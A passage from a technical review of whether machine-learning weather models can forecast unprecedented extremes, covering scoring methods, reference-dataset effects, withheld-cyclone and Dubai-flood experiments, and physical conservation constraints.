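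The random draw predicts the right number of very hot days, but its bias on those days is no smaller than the conditional mean's, and its squared error is larger. HRES, by contrast, had a smaller bias and a smaller error on records than the learned models. The difference in target can therefore explain why learned models forecast too few records but not, by itself, why HRES had a smaller error. It also doesn't explain the effect of lead time well. One or two days ahead there is little uncertainty to average over, so a conditional mean and a single simulation should nearly agree, but Zhang and colleagues found the widest gap at those lead times.

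HRES may resemble the third row of the table more than the second. It starts from the best estimate of the atmosphere rather than a randomly perturbed one, so at short range it may keep most of the predictable information and still produce extremes of realistic strength. Such a forecast loses very little accuracy on ordinary days and gains a lot on hot ones. That would fit the finding that HRES's errors over all weather are about as large as those of the learned models, whereas a random draw would have errors 40 per cent larger. The learned models' deficit would then still come from averaging, though less directly than the phrase "one possible evolution" suggests.

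HRES's grid may also give it an advantage. Wessel and colleagues report that on record days in 2022, HRES lay above the mean of ECMWF's ensemble in more than 80 per cent of cases, and often in the ensemble's top fifth. They attribute this to HRES being a single simulation, which does not shrink towards the mean. But an arbitrary member of the ensemble should lie above the ensemble mean only about half the time, even on record days, so HRES must have differed systematically from the members. In 2022 it ran on a finer grid than the ensemble, and the reference data, HRES-fc0, come from the same model on the same grid, so a warm valley that the ensemble blurs would appear in both HRES and the reference data.

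The models may still be failing to extrapolate. The best evidence that averaging doesn't fully explain the errors is the precision–recall test by Zhang and colleagues, in which GraphCast did worse than HRES even with its forecasts shifted upwards. But that test scored the two models against different references, which matters a great deal for records.

### Scoring extremes without rewarding exaggeration

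The last row of the table shows the forecaster's dilemma. Adding 3 °C to every forecast halves the error on days that reach 40 °C, but it nearly doubles the error over all days, and the forecasts then predict 40 °C three and a half times as often as it occurs. A test that selects days by their outcome leaves out these false alarms.

The *threshold-weighted CRPS* avoids the problem. It keeps every day but counts only the part of the distribution above a threshold t:

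twCRPS = ∫ from t to ∞ of (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

For a single-valued forecast, this score equals the absolute error after raising every value below the threshold t to t. Both misses and false alarms increase it. With a threshold of 40 °C, a forecast of 37 °C on a day that reaches 41 °C scores 1 °C, and a forecast of 42 °C on a day that reaches 35 °C scores 2 °C. When the forecast and outcome are both below 40 °C, the score is zero.

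This still leaves single-valued forecasts with different targets. In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) address this by applying the same statistical correction to every model before scoring it. For each place and lead time, their method uses a year or so of past forecasts and outcomes to turn each single value into a probability distribution. It picks the set of distributions with the lowest average CRPS, subject to the rule that a higher forecast may never lead to a lower distribution. This lowest average, the *potential CRPS*, measures how much information a forecast gives about the outcome once a user has learned how to interpret it.

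The potential CRPS depends only on the order of the forecasts. In the table above, the conditional mean, the enlarged mean and the mean plus 3 °C would all get the same score, and only the random draw would do worse. Gneiting and colleagues show this in a simulation with four forecasts built from the same information. The mean had the lowest RMSE, the median the lowest absolute error and the 90th percentile the lowest error under a score designed for high quantiles, but all four had a potential CRPS of 3.52.

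They then compared real forecasts for 2020 that all started from ECMWF's operational analysis and were scored against it. GraphCast had a better potential CRPS than HRES for pressure, temperature and wind at each of five lead times from one to ten days. Pangu-Weather beat HRES on pressure and wind but not on temperature.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues combine the correction with the threshold-weighted score in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*. They use forecasts for 2020, the main test year of Zhang and colleagues, and get the opposite ranking from that study. GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records for every variable, type of record and lead time they examined, including rainfall. Their explanation is that a learned model's values on extreme days may be too moderate but still higher than its values on other days. A forecaster who knows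 that the temperature often reaches 40 °C when the model predicts 37 °C can adjust the forecast accordingly.

The result is weaker evidence against a soft cap than it appears. A forecast that rises by half a degree for every degree above the old record still ranks the days in the right order, so the correction completely removes the cap before it can affect the score. The comparison does show that the learned models retain information about how extreme a day will be.

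A forecaster also could not obtain this potential skill in practice by applying the same correction, because Biegert and colleagues fitted it to the 2020 outcomes, including the records. When fitted to earlier years, the method can only redistribute probability among values that have already occurred, so it gives every new record a probability of zero. This is a much more severe extrapolation problem than anyone has attributed to the weather models. Their 1.5-degree grid (about 170 km per cell at the equator) also removes much of the local detail that HRES might forecast better.

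Biegert, Allen and Sebastian Lerch then worked with Zhongwei Zhang, first author of the record benchmark, on *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026). They tested HRES against GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora on the heat, cold and wind records of 2022, starting all four models from the same analysis and scoring them against it. The ranking depended on the score:

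- On observed records only, HRES generally had the lowest squared error at all lead times.
- Under a squared error that weights extremes but keeps all days, Aurora was generally best, and HRES was worst at longer lead times.
- Under the threshold-weighted potential CRPS, HRES was best at short lead times but not consistently so later.

The learned models forecast records less often than HRES, so most of their penalty came from misses, while most of HRES's came from false alarms. This supports Wessel and colleagues on the longer lead times. At short lead times, however, HRES still did better after a correction that removes the effect of averaging, with a common starting state and reference. It seems to have had better information about records one or two days ahead, at least about records in its own analysis.

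### A test with probability forecasts

The cleanest way to avoid the difference in target is to use models that forecast a whole distribution. Running a deterministic model many times is a poor substitute. In *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026), Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues built 50-member ensembles from GraphCast, FuXi and a third model by slightly altering the starting state. This narrowed the gap to ECMWF's ensemble and to the learned ensemble AIFS ENS but did not close it. The choice of model mattered more than the method of altering the starting state.

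Wessel and colleagues therefore chose two models trained to produce distributions, the operational version of GenCast (which they call WeatherGen) and WeatherNext 2. They compared 56 WeatherGen members and 64 WeatherNext 2 members with the 50 perturbed members of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using scores that adjust for ensemble size. The test covers temperature 2 m above all land in 2022, with forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. They define records much as Zhang and colleagues did, but separately for each hour of the day, so an unusually warm night can count as well as a hot afternoon. They take the observed values from HRES-fc0.

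National weather services rarely issue raw ensemble output, so Wessel and colleagues also included a statistically corrected version of ECMWF's ensemble. For each grid cell and lead time it replaces the members with a normal distribution:

mean = a + b × (ensemble mean) + a seasonal term

variance = γ + δ × (ensemble variance)

They estimated the coefficients from forecasts for 2018 and 2019 and applied them to 2022. The results for records were as follows.

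| Forecast | Brier score on records at 72 hours, improvement over the raw physics-based ensemble | Records above every member, all lead times |
|---|---|---|
| Raw physics-based ensemble | – | 39–45% |
| Corrected physics-based ensemble | 14% | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The learned models' advantage did not shrink as the events became rarer. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score by 23 per cent for values above the 90th percentile and by 24 per cent for records. If the learned models had a serious problem with unprecedented heat that the physics-based ensemble did not have, the improvement would probably be smaller for records.

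Their probabilities were also close to the observed frequencies. Records occurred 0.97 times as often as WeatherNext 2 predicted, but 1.48 times as often as the raw physics-based ensemble predicted. In London on 19 July 2022, when southern England broke its heat records, the observed temperature was above every member of ECMWF's ensemble 36 and 12 hours ahead, but the learned models, WeatherGen in particular, gave it substantial probability.

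The corrected ensemble suggests that a good part of the learned models' lead does not reflect better knowledge of the weather. A simple adjustment of the ensemble's mean and spread cut its share of missed records to the level of the learned models, so most of those misses came from the ensemble being too cool and too narrow near the ground. The learned models' Brier scores on records still work out about 8 and 12 per cent lower than the corrected ensemble's, so they keep a smaller lead.

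The share of missed records can also mislead, because it counts only days when a record occurred. The corrected ensemble did well on this measure partly because it over-forecast records, which occurred only 0.72 times as often as it predicted. The Brier score penalises over-forecasting, and the learned models stayed ahead on that score.

The lead varied by region. WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble's Brier score by more than 30 per cent in Asia, but by only 9 to 12 per cent in Australia and the southern mid-latitudes. WeatherGen's advantage on records in those two regions was only 1 to 2 per cent. For temperature about 1.5 km above sea level, the hybrid model NeuralGCM beat the physics-based ensemble at most thresholds, but the difference for records was not statistically significant.

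### Which records occurred

The choice between ERA5 and HRES-fc0 as the reference matters much more for records than for averages, because a record in one is often not a record in the other. For 2022, Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 record cases in ERA5 and 795,818 in HRES-fc0. Only 317,268 appear in both, which is about half of the ERA5 records and 40 per cent of the HRES-fc0 records. Many of the unmatched cases, however, have a counterpart on a nearby day or in a neighbouring cell.

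Much of this comes from differences in resolution. ERA5 has a resolution of about 31 km and HRES about 9 km (one passage of the preprint swaps the two figures), so they represent mountains and coastlines differently. Both counts use record thresholds from ERA5. Suppose HRES-fc0 is always 1 °C warmer than ERA5 in a mountain cell where the old record is 30 °C. A day that reaches 29.5 °C in ERA5 is then 30.5 °C in HRES-fc0 and counts as a record only because of that offset.

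The supplement to *Beyond the record* reaches a similar conclusion with a baseline of 1979–2021. For 2022, HRES-fc0 contained 1.9 times as many months with record heat as ERA5, and seven times as many grid cells where the old record fell by more than two standard deviations. Systematic offsets between the datasets, not that year's weather, caused most of the difference.

The models' ranking depends on the reference dataset. Against HRES-fc0, the two operational learned models beat ECMWF's ensemble at every threshold. Against ERA5, their Brier scores on records were better than the ensemble's for forecasts valid at 12 UTC, which is daytime over most land, but worse for those valid at 00 UTC. Most of their deficit came from cases that are records only in HRES-fc0. The learned models gave these a high probability, which counts as a false alarm when ERA5 is the reference. By contrast, an older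 version of GenCast, trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020, clearly beat the physics-based ensemble against ERA5 but came last against HRES-fc0.

A learned model thus reproduces the peculiarities of the dataset it last trained on. Part of its apparent skill on records may come from having learned where that dataset runs warm rather than from an ability to forecast unprecedented weather. The same caution applies to HRES in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, because the operational comparison scored it against its own starting states.

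Weather stations offer a more independent check, although both datasets draw on their measurements. Wessel and colleagues compared the forecasts with 5,778 stations and defined records by each station's own history. WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score on records by 10 per cent at 72 hours and 19 per cent at 84 hours, and WeatherGen by 7 and 16 per cent. The advantage at 72 hours remained, but it was less than half of that measured against HRES-fc0. About half of the station records still lay above every member of the learned ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based one, so neither kind of model captured local extremes well.

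Wessel and colleagues also applied a version of the Brier score that allows for errors in the reference. It treats the disagreement between the datasets as random misclassification and estimates how often each forecast would have matched the actual weather. The learned models scored better whichever dataset served as the reference. This supports their conclusion, but the disagreement follows mountains and coasts, so it is not really random. The estimate also becomes unreliable where the datasets disagree most.

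### What the 2022 test can say about extrapolation

The test covers only near-surface temperature in a single year. Temperature varies smoothly in space and time, which makes it easier to forecast and yields large samples, and Wessel and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to extreme rain or tropical cyclones. The test does not contradict the finding that learned models underestimate strong winds. ECMWF has also made its ensemble's grid finer since 2022, so a current comparison might give a different result.

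Some of the records may not have been new to the models, either. The thresholds are based on data up to 2017, but HRES has run on its present grid only since 2016, so a model fine-tuned on HRES-fc0 was trained on recent years, which could include a comparable event at the same location.

Wessel and colleagues say that their results do not rule out limits to extrapolation. They claim that such limits do not currently make learned probability forecasts of record heat worse than those of the operational physics-based ensemble. A model could forecast record heat as well as that ensemble and still fail on heat far beyond anything in its training data. To check for this, they suggest removing extreme events from the training data, retraining the model and testing it on events it was not trained on.

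## The case that success depends on similar events elsewhere in the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) removed strong tropical cyclones from an AI weather model's training data and tested whether it could still predict them (*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*). The model failed on Category 5 storms, the strongest class, when its training data contained no strong cyclones from any ocean basin, but it showed some skill when they were missing from only one basin.

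From this experiment and a study of the 2024 flood in Dubai, the group concludes that a learned model may forecast an event that is new to a region if similar events of at least the same strength occurred elsewhere in its training data. The model will probably fail if the data contain no such events from any region. The group calls learning from events in other regions *translocation* and learning from weaker events *extrapolation*. This sense of extrapolation is narrower than the general one, which covers any prediction outside the training regime.

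### Removing the strongest cyclones

The experiment used the original FourCastNet, which forecasts 20 atmospheric variables. It was the first leading model that outsiders could train themselves, and training it takes much less computing power than training GraphCast or Pangu-Weather. Sun and colleagues prepared five training sets from ERA5 data for 1979–2015. They measured a storm's strength by its lowest sea-level pressure, where lower pressure means a stronger storm. In ERA5, 988 hPa corresponds roughly to Category 3.

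| Version | Samples removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Fairly accurate, somewhat too weak |
| Rand | 25%, at random, sparing all strong cyclones | Much like Full |
| noTC | 25%, all those with pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics | Far too weak |
| noWP | Those with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific | In that basin, clearly better than noTC, mostly worse than Full |
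| noNA | Those with pressure below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic | In that basin, clearly better than noTC, worse than Full |

The researchers trained five copies of the model on each set, starting from different random weights, for a total of 25 models. Each took about a week to train on four graphics processors. Fine-tuning an existing FourCastNet would have taken less computing, but its training data already included the storms in question.

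The study tested forecasts of 20 cyclones from 2018–2023, which it treats as Category 5 because their pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. Forecasts started one day before and one day after each storm passed 988 hPa, each time from 51 slightly different starting states. With five copies of the model, that makes 5,100 forecasts per version for each starting time.

Hurricane Lee of 2023 is a typical case. Its winds strengthened by 140 km/h within 24 hours. The Full and Rand models forecast the strengthening about a day late, but the pressure dropped below 970 hPa in almost all of their 255 forecasts. In every forecast from the noTC model, the storm weakened at first and then recovered slowly, and the pressure stayed above 980 hPa for all five days. A forecaster relying on noTC would have expected a moderate Category 3 storm and had no sign that anything was wrong.

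Across all 20 storms, noTC had some skill on the first day when it started from the weaker stage. Once the real storm neared 988 hPa, the forecast strengthening slowed sharply, and the forecast pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. When noTC started from the stronger stage, where even the input was outside its training regime, it forecast weakening. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the model was becoming unstable and about to break down.

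Standard scores did not reveal this, because Full, Rand and noTC had similar errors for global weather, tropical weather and Category 1 and 2 cyclones. The noTC version also forecast the tracks of the Category 5 storms about as well as Full did. Large-scale winds mostly determine a cyclone's path, and those winds are not rare.

noTC's training data also still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa. Sun and colleagues believe these did not help because they work differently from tropical cyclones. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from condensing water vapour, and its winds peak near the centre. Storms at higher latitudes grow from temperature contrasts, and very low pressure there often comes with weak wind. If they are right, a training example helps only if its whole set of variables evolves similarly to that of the event being forecast.

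The one-basin versions did much better. Both forecast strengthening for every test storm in the relevant basin, from either starting time, and often predicted pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of the 13 Western Pacific storms, noWP was about as good as Full. The authors suggest that the one-basin versions may still have trailed Full because they trained on fewer strong storms. That is plausible for the Western Pacific, which accounted for about 51 per cent of the samples removed from noTC. But the North Atlantic accounted for only about 9 per cent, so noNA did worse than Full on Atlantic storms despite training on roughly nine-tenths of the strong-cyclone samples. Part of what the network learns may therefore be specific to a region, although the test included at most seven Atlantic storms.

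### What the experiment isolates

Unlike the comparisons with HRES, this experiment varies only the training data and keeps the architecture, training objective, resolution and reference the same. Averaging over possible outcomes makes even the Full version's storms too weak, so the effect of the missing storms is the gap between Full and noTC. Rand rules out the smaller training set as the cause of that gap. The researchers also know exactly which storms are missing, whereas a weather event that sets a local record may have any number of precedents elsewhere in the training data.

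In a real cyclone, the pressure gradient balances the forces from the Earth's rotation and the air's curved path. Forecasts from both Full and noTC violated this balance to a similar degree within about 200 km of the centre, so the violation cannot explain why only noTC failed.

The noTC model can forecast tropical pressures somewhat lower than any in its training data, so the failure is not a hard cap. A pressure of 980 hPa is 8 hPa below the lowest tropical pressure in that data, while a storm at 970 hPa is 18 hPa below it. For forecasts from the weaker stage, this gives a value of about 0.4 for a in the soft-cap formula, r + a × d. The experiment also leaves a wide gap between training and test, from Category 2 to Category 5. A model might cope better with a storm only slightly stronger than any in its data.

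The method of removal may make the task harder than a natural gap in the record would. Each training example pairs a state with what followed, so the team removed every state below 988 hPa along with the two states before it. Suppose that half of all storms at 990 hPa deepen to 984 hPa within six hours and the other half weaken to 993 hPa. The average outcome is 988.5 hPa. After the removal, only the weakening storms remain, and the best forecast from the remaining data is 993 hPa. A network could learn from this that storms near the threshold always weaken. In the natural record, strong storms become gradually rarer, with no fixed cutoff. The one-basin results reduce this concern, because the models still forecast strengthening in the basin where their training data had the same artificial cutoff.

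It is less certain how far the result applies to other models or other types of extreme weather, since it comes from testing FourCastNet, a 2022 model, on cyclones. Sun and colleagues expect newer models to fail in the same way because they also learn to map one state to the next without physical equations, and they write that "the burden of proof is on anyone who claims" otherwise. Checking this expectation for GraphCast would require retraining the model, which would be very expensive.

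ERA5 also limits what the experiment can show about real storms. Its grid is too coarse to resolve a cyclone's core, so its cyclones are weaker than real ones. More than 20 real Category 5 storms occurred in 2018–2023, but only 20 storms met the 970 hPa criterion in ERA5. The experiment therefore shows how a network handles cyclones stronger than any of the weakened ones it was trained on.

### The Dubai flood

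On 16 April 2024, a storm flooded much of the United Arab Emirates. The wettest station recorded 259.5 mm of rain in 24 hours, and Dubai Airport recorded 144 mm, about a year and a half's worth (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*). *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of a 2026 article in *Science Advances*, examined whether learned models had forecast the storm. The paper used ERA5 as the reference, despite that dataset's known weaknesses for rain, because the models had been trained on it.

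| Source | Peak 12-hour rainfall, averaged over 100 km × 100 km around Dubai |
|---|---|
| Highest value in training | 33 mm |
| ERA5, 16 April 2024 | 60 mm |
| GraphCast, 5 days ahead | 55 mm |
| GraphCast, 8 days ahead | about 41 mm |
| FuXi, 5 days ahead | about 25 mm |
| FuXi, 1 day ahead | 44 mm |

GraphCast also got the location and circulation right, though its rainfall total for the whole event was about 15 per cent too low. ECMWF's learned model AIFS did similarly well, even eight days ahead. The case shows that a learned model can forecast far more rain for a region than was ever recorded there in its training data. It isn't evidence that learned models are better, because ECMWF's physics-based model also forecast the event fairly accurately.

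The northward wind and the humidity near Dubai were each high during the event but had precedents there. Together they carried more moisture northward than at any time in the region's training data. However, the same combination was fairly common across the band between 20° and 50°N, where many similar storms had produced as much rain or more.

This makes translocation possible but does not prove it. As further evidence, the team calculated how much the six-hour rain forecast for Dubai changes when each input value changes slightly. In GraphCast, nearby inputs mattered most, but inputs from the eastern Atlantic to the eastern Pacific also had an effect. This is weak evidence because it shows how today's distant weather affects the forecast, not how past distant storms affected training. GraphCast applies the same learned weights across the globe, so it could use what it learned from a storm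 in Florida without any input from Florida. Sun and colleagues accept that a wide field of influence does not guarantee translocation.

A revised version of the preprint adds a more direct test. Retraining GraphCast from scratch would have taken too much compute, so the preprint instead fine-tunes it on data for 2008–2017 in which the rainfall of similar storms is capped at 30 mm per 12 hours everywhere except in a 5° × 5° box around Dubai. If GraphCast relied only on Dubai's own weaker rainfalls, the cap should make no difference. Instead, its forecast for the flood dropped from 55 mm to slightly above 30 mm. The fine-tuned model still predicted the circulation correctly, its global scores hardly changed, and its rainfall distribution in the tropics stayed much the same.

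The test shows clearly that GraphCast applies what it learns about storms elsewhere to Dubai. It shows less clearly that the original forecast depended on stronger storms elsewhere. Capping replaces real examples of heavy rain with false ones, in which violent storms never bring more than 30 mm. Even a network that had extrapolated from weaker storms around the world would forecast less rain after such training. Removing the storms altogether, as in the cyclone experiment, would avoid this problem. A model fine-tuned for equally long on unaltered data would also have been a better control than the original GraphCast.

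### Whether similarity predicts success

The explanation is only useful for forecasting if someone can tell before an event whether the training data contain anything similar. For Dubai, Sun and colleagues defined similar events by four criteria:

- The event was a cyclone outside the tropics, which they found by tracking pressure minima in ERA5.
- It occurred between November and April.
- Its centre was more than 500 km from any tropical cyclone.
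- The highest rainfall within 1,500 km of its centre exceeded 60 mm in 12 hours.

A forecaster could state the type of storm and the season in advance, but the 60 mm threshold matches the rainfall of the event itself. The threshold may also be too lenient, because the Dubai figure is an average over a 100 km box in which some spots received more than 100 mm. If the threshold applies to single grid points, some of the "comparable" storms were weaker than Dubai's. However, the training data did include stronger storms, the strongest of which brought 126 mm.

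In the cyclone study, too, the authors explained only after seeing the results why storms outside the tropics had not helped. An explanation that counts events as similar when the forecast succeeds and different when it fails cannot be refuted. To avoid this, researchers could choose the variables that drive a type of event, map their joint distribution in the training data, and use that map to predict which unseen events a model will forecast well. For Dubai, wind and humidity were the obvious variables only to people who already knew how the storm had produced its rain.

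Similar events elsewhere in the training data do not guarantee success. GraphCast's five-day forecasts of the five heaviest rainfalls from comparable storms in 2020–2023 peaked at 30 to 60 mm, whereas ERA5 has about 90 to 100 mm. All five rainfalls, including one in Florida in December 2023, were within the range of the training data. The Dubai forecast of 55 mm is therefore near the top of GraphCast's range for these storms, and it may have succeeded partly because 60 mm is moderate by global standards.

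FuXi trained on much the same storms as GraphCast but forecast too little rain five days ahead. Sun and colleagues attribute this mainly to smoothing. Neural networks learn broad patterns more easily than fine ones, and FuXi's training for long lead times increases the smoothing. Its one-day forecast of 44 mm exceeded the regional maximum, so a lack of similar events in the training data cannot be the main reason for the failure at five days. Smoothing could also hide a real ability to extrapolate, and Sun and colleagues do not rule out that GraphCast has some.

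Evidence from other studies is sparse. Messori and colleagues cite FuXi-S2S, a longer-range version of FuXi, which forecast cold spells in Eurasia three to four weeks ahead, further than physics-based systems could. It did less well on a cold spell whose unusual circulation had few counterparts in the training data. That fits the explanation, but it is only one case. *Beyond the record* reports good results on record heat and cold, which also fit. The preprint presents them as a challenge to the claim that learned models generally fail beyond historical extremes, but its records are local, so a model could have used hotter or colder examples from other regions.

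### Newer models on 178 cyclones

The withheld-cyclone experiment used a deterministic model from 2022. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested three probabilistic models, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. They studied 178 tropical cyclones that reached at least hurricane strength. For 125 storms from 2021–2023, they used versions of GenCast and FourCastNet 3 trained only on ERA5. For 53 storms from 2025, they used FGN and the operational GenCast, both of which their developers had fine-tuned on HRES-fc0. Each forecast covered 15 days and started about 12 hours before the first wind report for the storm.

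The location score was calculated by turning the positions in each ensemble into a map of probability density and taking its value where the storm really was. This rewards an ensemble that includes two possible paths, whereas the average position might lie between them, where no storm will go. In the earlier period, GenCast did better than ECMWF's ensemble on 68 per cent of the storms and FourCastNet 3 on 58 per cent. In 2025, FGN did better on about 90 per cent and the operational GenCast on 78 per cent.

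The learned models also predicted the weather around the storms better than ECMWF's ensemble. In 2025, FGN and GenCast had lower CRPS for a combination of pressure, wind and geopotential at most lead times, and their relative lead was larger near cyclones than over the whole globe. If learned models were generally poor at rare events, their lead should be smaller near cyclones.

However, FGN and GenCast underestimated the strongest wind in HRES-fc0 at short and medium lead times, while the average error of ECMWF's ensemble stayed below 10 per cent. Both learned models' distributions of highest wind and lowest pressure were closer to ERA5 than to HRES-fc0, even though HRES-fc0 was the more recent training data.

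This points to a limit that comes from the models' training data. If ERA5's cyclones are too weak, a network that reproduces them perfectly will forecast weak cyclones, however many it trains on. Training data with stronger, better resolved storms could fix this, but a model that cannot extrapolate would still fail on any storm stronger than those in the new data. Sun and colleagues measured this failure to extrapolate against ERA5 itself, so ERA5's weak cyclones cannot account for the gap between Full and noTC.

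Inheritance from ERA5 does not fully explain the newer models' errors either. GenCast's peak winds were too weak at short and medium lead times even when compared with ERA5. FourCastNet 3 had a smaller bias for the first six days, although its overall scores near cyclones were worse. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that a resemblance to ERA5 does not prove that ERA5 caused the weakness. The storms and model versions differ between the two periods they compare, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of fine-tuning.

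They also checked whether strong winds coincide with low pressure, as they should. After replacing each value with its rank, which removes any overall bias in strength, they found a correlation of −0.83 for FGN, −0.84 for GenCast and −0.88 for HRES-fc0. The forecast storms are too weak but largely keep the normal relationship between wind and pressure. This kind of error may be easier to correct afterwards than a forecast that a strengthening storm will weaken.

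The results provide little evidence about storms stronger than any in the training data, because these models had trained on decades of intense cyclones. The researchers also selected storms that had occurred, so false alarms did not count. The location scores cover only the 147 storms that enough members of every ensemble had reproduced. Other tests have turned out differently. In TCBench, another 2026 benchmark, the American physics-based ensemble beat the learned ones on a probabilistic score for tracks, as Chalumeau and colleagues note. Messori and colleagues point out that conclusions about intensity can reverse when researchers replace ERA5 with observed storm data.

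### Adding rare events to the training data

If models need examples, adding more is the obvious remedy. Giving rare events more weight in the training objective can help with those already in the data, but not with those that are missing. The one-basin versions of FourCastNet suggest what extra examples can achieve. They had the same architecture as noTC, but their training data kept strong cyclones from other basins, which was enough for them to forecast Category 5 strength for many storms in the basin that had no examples.

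Researchers have to generate training examples of events that have never occurred. Sun and colleagues favour doing this with physics-based models and *rare-event sampling*. The model runs many simulations side by side, and at intervals an algorithm drops those moving away from the extreme and copies those moving towards it, with small changes. Because the algorithm records how often it has copied each simulation, it can still estimate the event's probability. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) explores using a fast learned model to help identify simulations likely to reach the extreme. Researchers could then add the simulated extremes to the learned model's training data.

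Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, search for extremes more directly. They start from an ordinary hurricane and look for a small change to the starting state that would turn it into a disaster. Their method uses NeuralGCM, through which a computer can calculate how each input value affects the outcome, and it minimises

J = (h − g)² + α × (change to the starting state)² + β × (change in the first hour)²

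Here h measures the forecast pressure at a chosen place on the US east coast, and g is a very low target pressure. The second term keeps the starting state close to the real one, and the third suppresses noise. After 1,000 rounds of small adjustments to the starting state, the forecast for Hurricane Fiona in 2022 turned the storm west towards the coast, as Hurricane Sandy had done in 2012. The real Fiona moved north to Canada. The forecast storm's pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size came close to this result.

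Hakim and Agrawal suggest such storms as training data, among other uses, but the method gives no probability for the storms it finds, so a developer wouldn't know how many to add. NeuralGCM also ran on a grid of 2.8 degrees, far too coarse to resolve the core of a hurricane. Part of NeuralGCM is itself a network trained on ERA5, so a model trained on its storms could also inherit NeuralGCM's errors.

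Purely generative models are the least certain source. When Sun and colleagues published their experiment in 2025, nobody had shown that such models could produce physically realistic extremes beyond their own training data. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports an encouraging result for rainfall. Its model, StormGen, was trained without the 96 most extreme storm periods, as defined by a combination of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey. Given only the initial rainfall of each withheld storm and a general instruction to produce an extreme one, StormGen generated many storms in the excluded range. However, producing intense rain on request is easier than forecasting when it will occur, and a generated storm of the right size may still be physically unrealistic.

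To test the remedy directly, researchers could add synthetic Category 5 cyclones to the noTC training set and compare the retrained model with Full. Sun and colleagues raise the idea but did not try it. They note that researchers would first have to work out how to fit an artificial cyclone into a realistic global weather state without causing unphysical forecasts.

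## The case for building physical laws into the model

More training examples widen the range of weather a model has learned from, but some weather will always fall outside that range. Conservation laws hold in all weather, however unusual. For example, water that evaporates must stay in the air or fall again. Researchers who want to build these laws into learned models argue that doing so rules out some wrong answers, so the models should make smaller errors in conditions missing from their training data.

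There is good evidence that learned models violate physical laws. It is less clear that these violations cause the models to fail on unprecedented weather, or that enforcing the laws would reduce those failures.

### What learned models get wrong

The total mass of dry air in the atmosphere is practically constant over a forecast. The amount of water in the air changes only through evaporation and precipitation, and the atmosphere's energy changes only through flows at its top and the surface.

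The first version of the Allen Institute's climate emulator, described in *ACE* (2023), had no conservation constraints. Its global water budget was usually off by less than 0.1 mm a day, compared with typical global rainfall of about 3 mm a day, but the error sometimes reached 0.4 mm a day. The average surface pressure due to dry air, which should stay constant, varied by up to 150 Pa, or about 0.15 per cent.

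Sha, Schreck and colleagues (2025), in *Improving AI weather prediction models using global mass and energy conservation schemes*, measured similar budgets in a version of FuXi that they trained on a one-degree grid. Its energy imbalance was on the order of 10¹⁶ watts, or roughly 20 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The ERA5 training data have imbalances of similar size, so the network learned much of its imbalance from them. FuXi also added a bias, because the changes in water and energy average near zero in ERA5 but not in FuXi's forecasts.

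Wind and pressure can also fail to fit together. Bonavita (2023), in *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models*, examined this in Pangu-Weather. Away from the equator and well above the ground, the large-scale wind has a speed of approximately

V = |∇Φ| / f

Here Φ is gravity times the height of a pressure surface, ∇Φ is its horizontal slope, and f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation at a given latitude. If the surface drops by 200 m over 1,000 km where f is 10⁻⁴ per second, the balanced wind is about 20 m/s. Real winds depart slightly from this balance, and the departures make air converge and rise, which produces clouds and rain.

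In Pangu-Weather, both the balanced wind and the departures from balance weakened as the forecast went on, and the departures weakened faster. Bonavita calculated vertical motion from the horizontal winds and found it about 40 per cent weaker than in forecasts from the physics-based model behind ERA5. These figures are averages over only a few days in September 2023.

Pangu-Weather's forecasts also lost fine detail. They had too little energy at wavelengths below about 500 to 700 km, even though the model's grid spacing is under 30 km. Bonavita's comparison with the mean of ECMWF's ensemble suggests that averaging over possible outcomes is only part of the cause. At 12 to 24 hours into the forecast, the ensemble mean still had nearly as much fine detail as ERA5, while Pangu-Weather had already lost much of it.

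More recent models have similar problems. The FuXi version trained by Sha and colleagues had too little energy at wavelengths of about 1,000 km and below. *Varda-single-1.0* (2026) presents a Swiss model with a 1 km grid. The model mostly matches or beats the operational physics-based forecasts, but it weakens peaks and rapid fluctuations, especially in rain and mountain winds. The paper attributes this weakening to training on squared error. Messori and colleagues cite a study of the windstorm Poly in which a regional learned model, Bris, missed the strongest winds near the centre and violated important dynamical balances.

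None of this shows that violating physical laws causes the models to fail on unprecedented weather. FuXi still beat HRES on most average scores in the tests by Sha and colleagues, despite its imbalances. In the withheld-cyclone experiment, even the version of FourCastNet that forecast strong cyclones fairly well violated the balance of forces near their centres.

### Penalties and exact constraints

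Developers can add a law to the training objective as a *soft constraint*:

loss = data error + w × (law residual)²

The law residual is the amount by which the output violates the law. For the global water budget, it is evaporation minus precipitation minus the change in stored water. The weight w sets how heavily training penalizes a violation relative to an ordinary forecast error. Physics-informed networks apply the same kind of penalty to a whole differential equation. Because the penalty acts only during training, the finished model can still violate the law, particularly on inputs unlike its training data.

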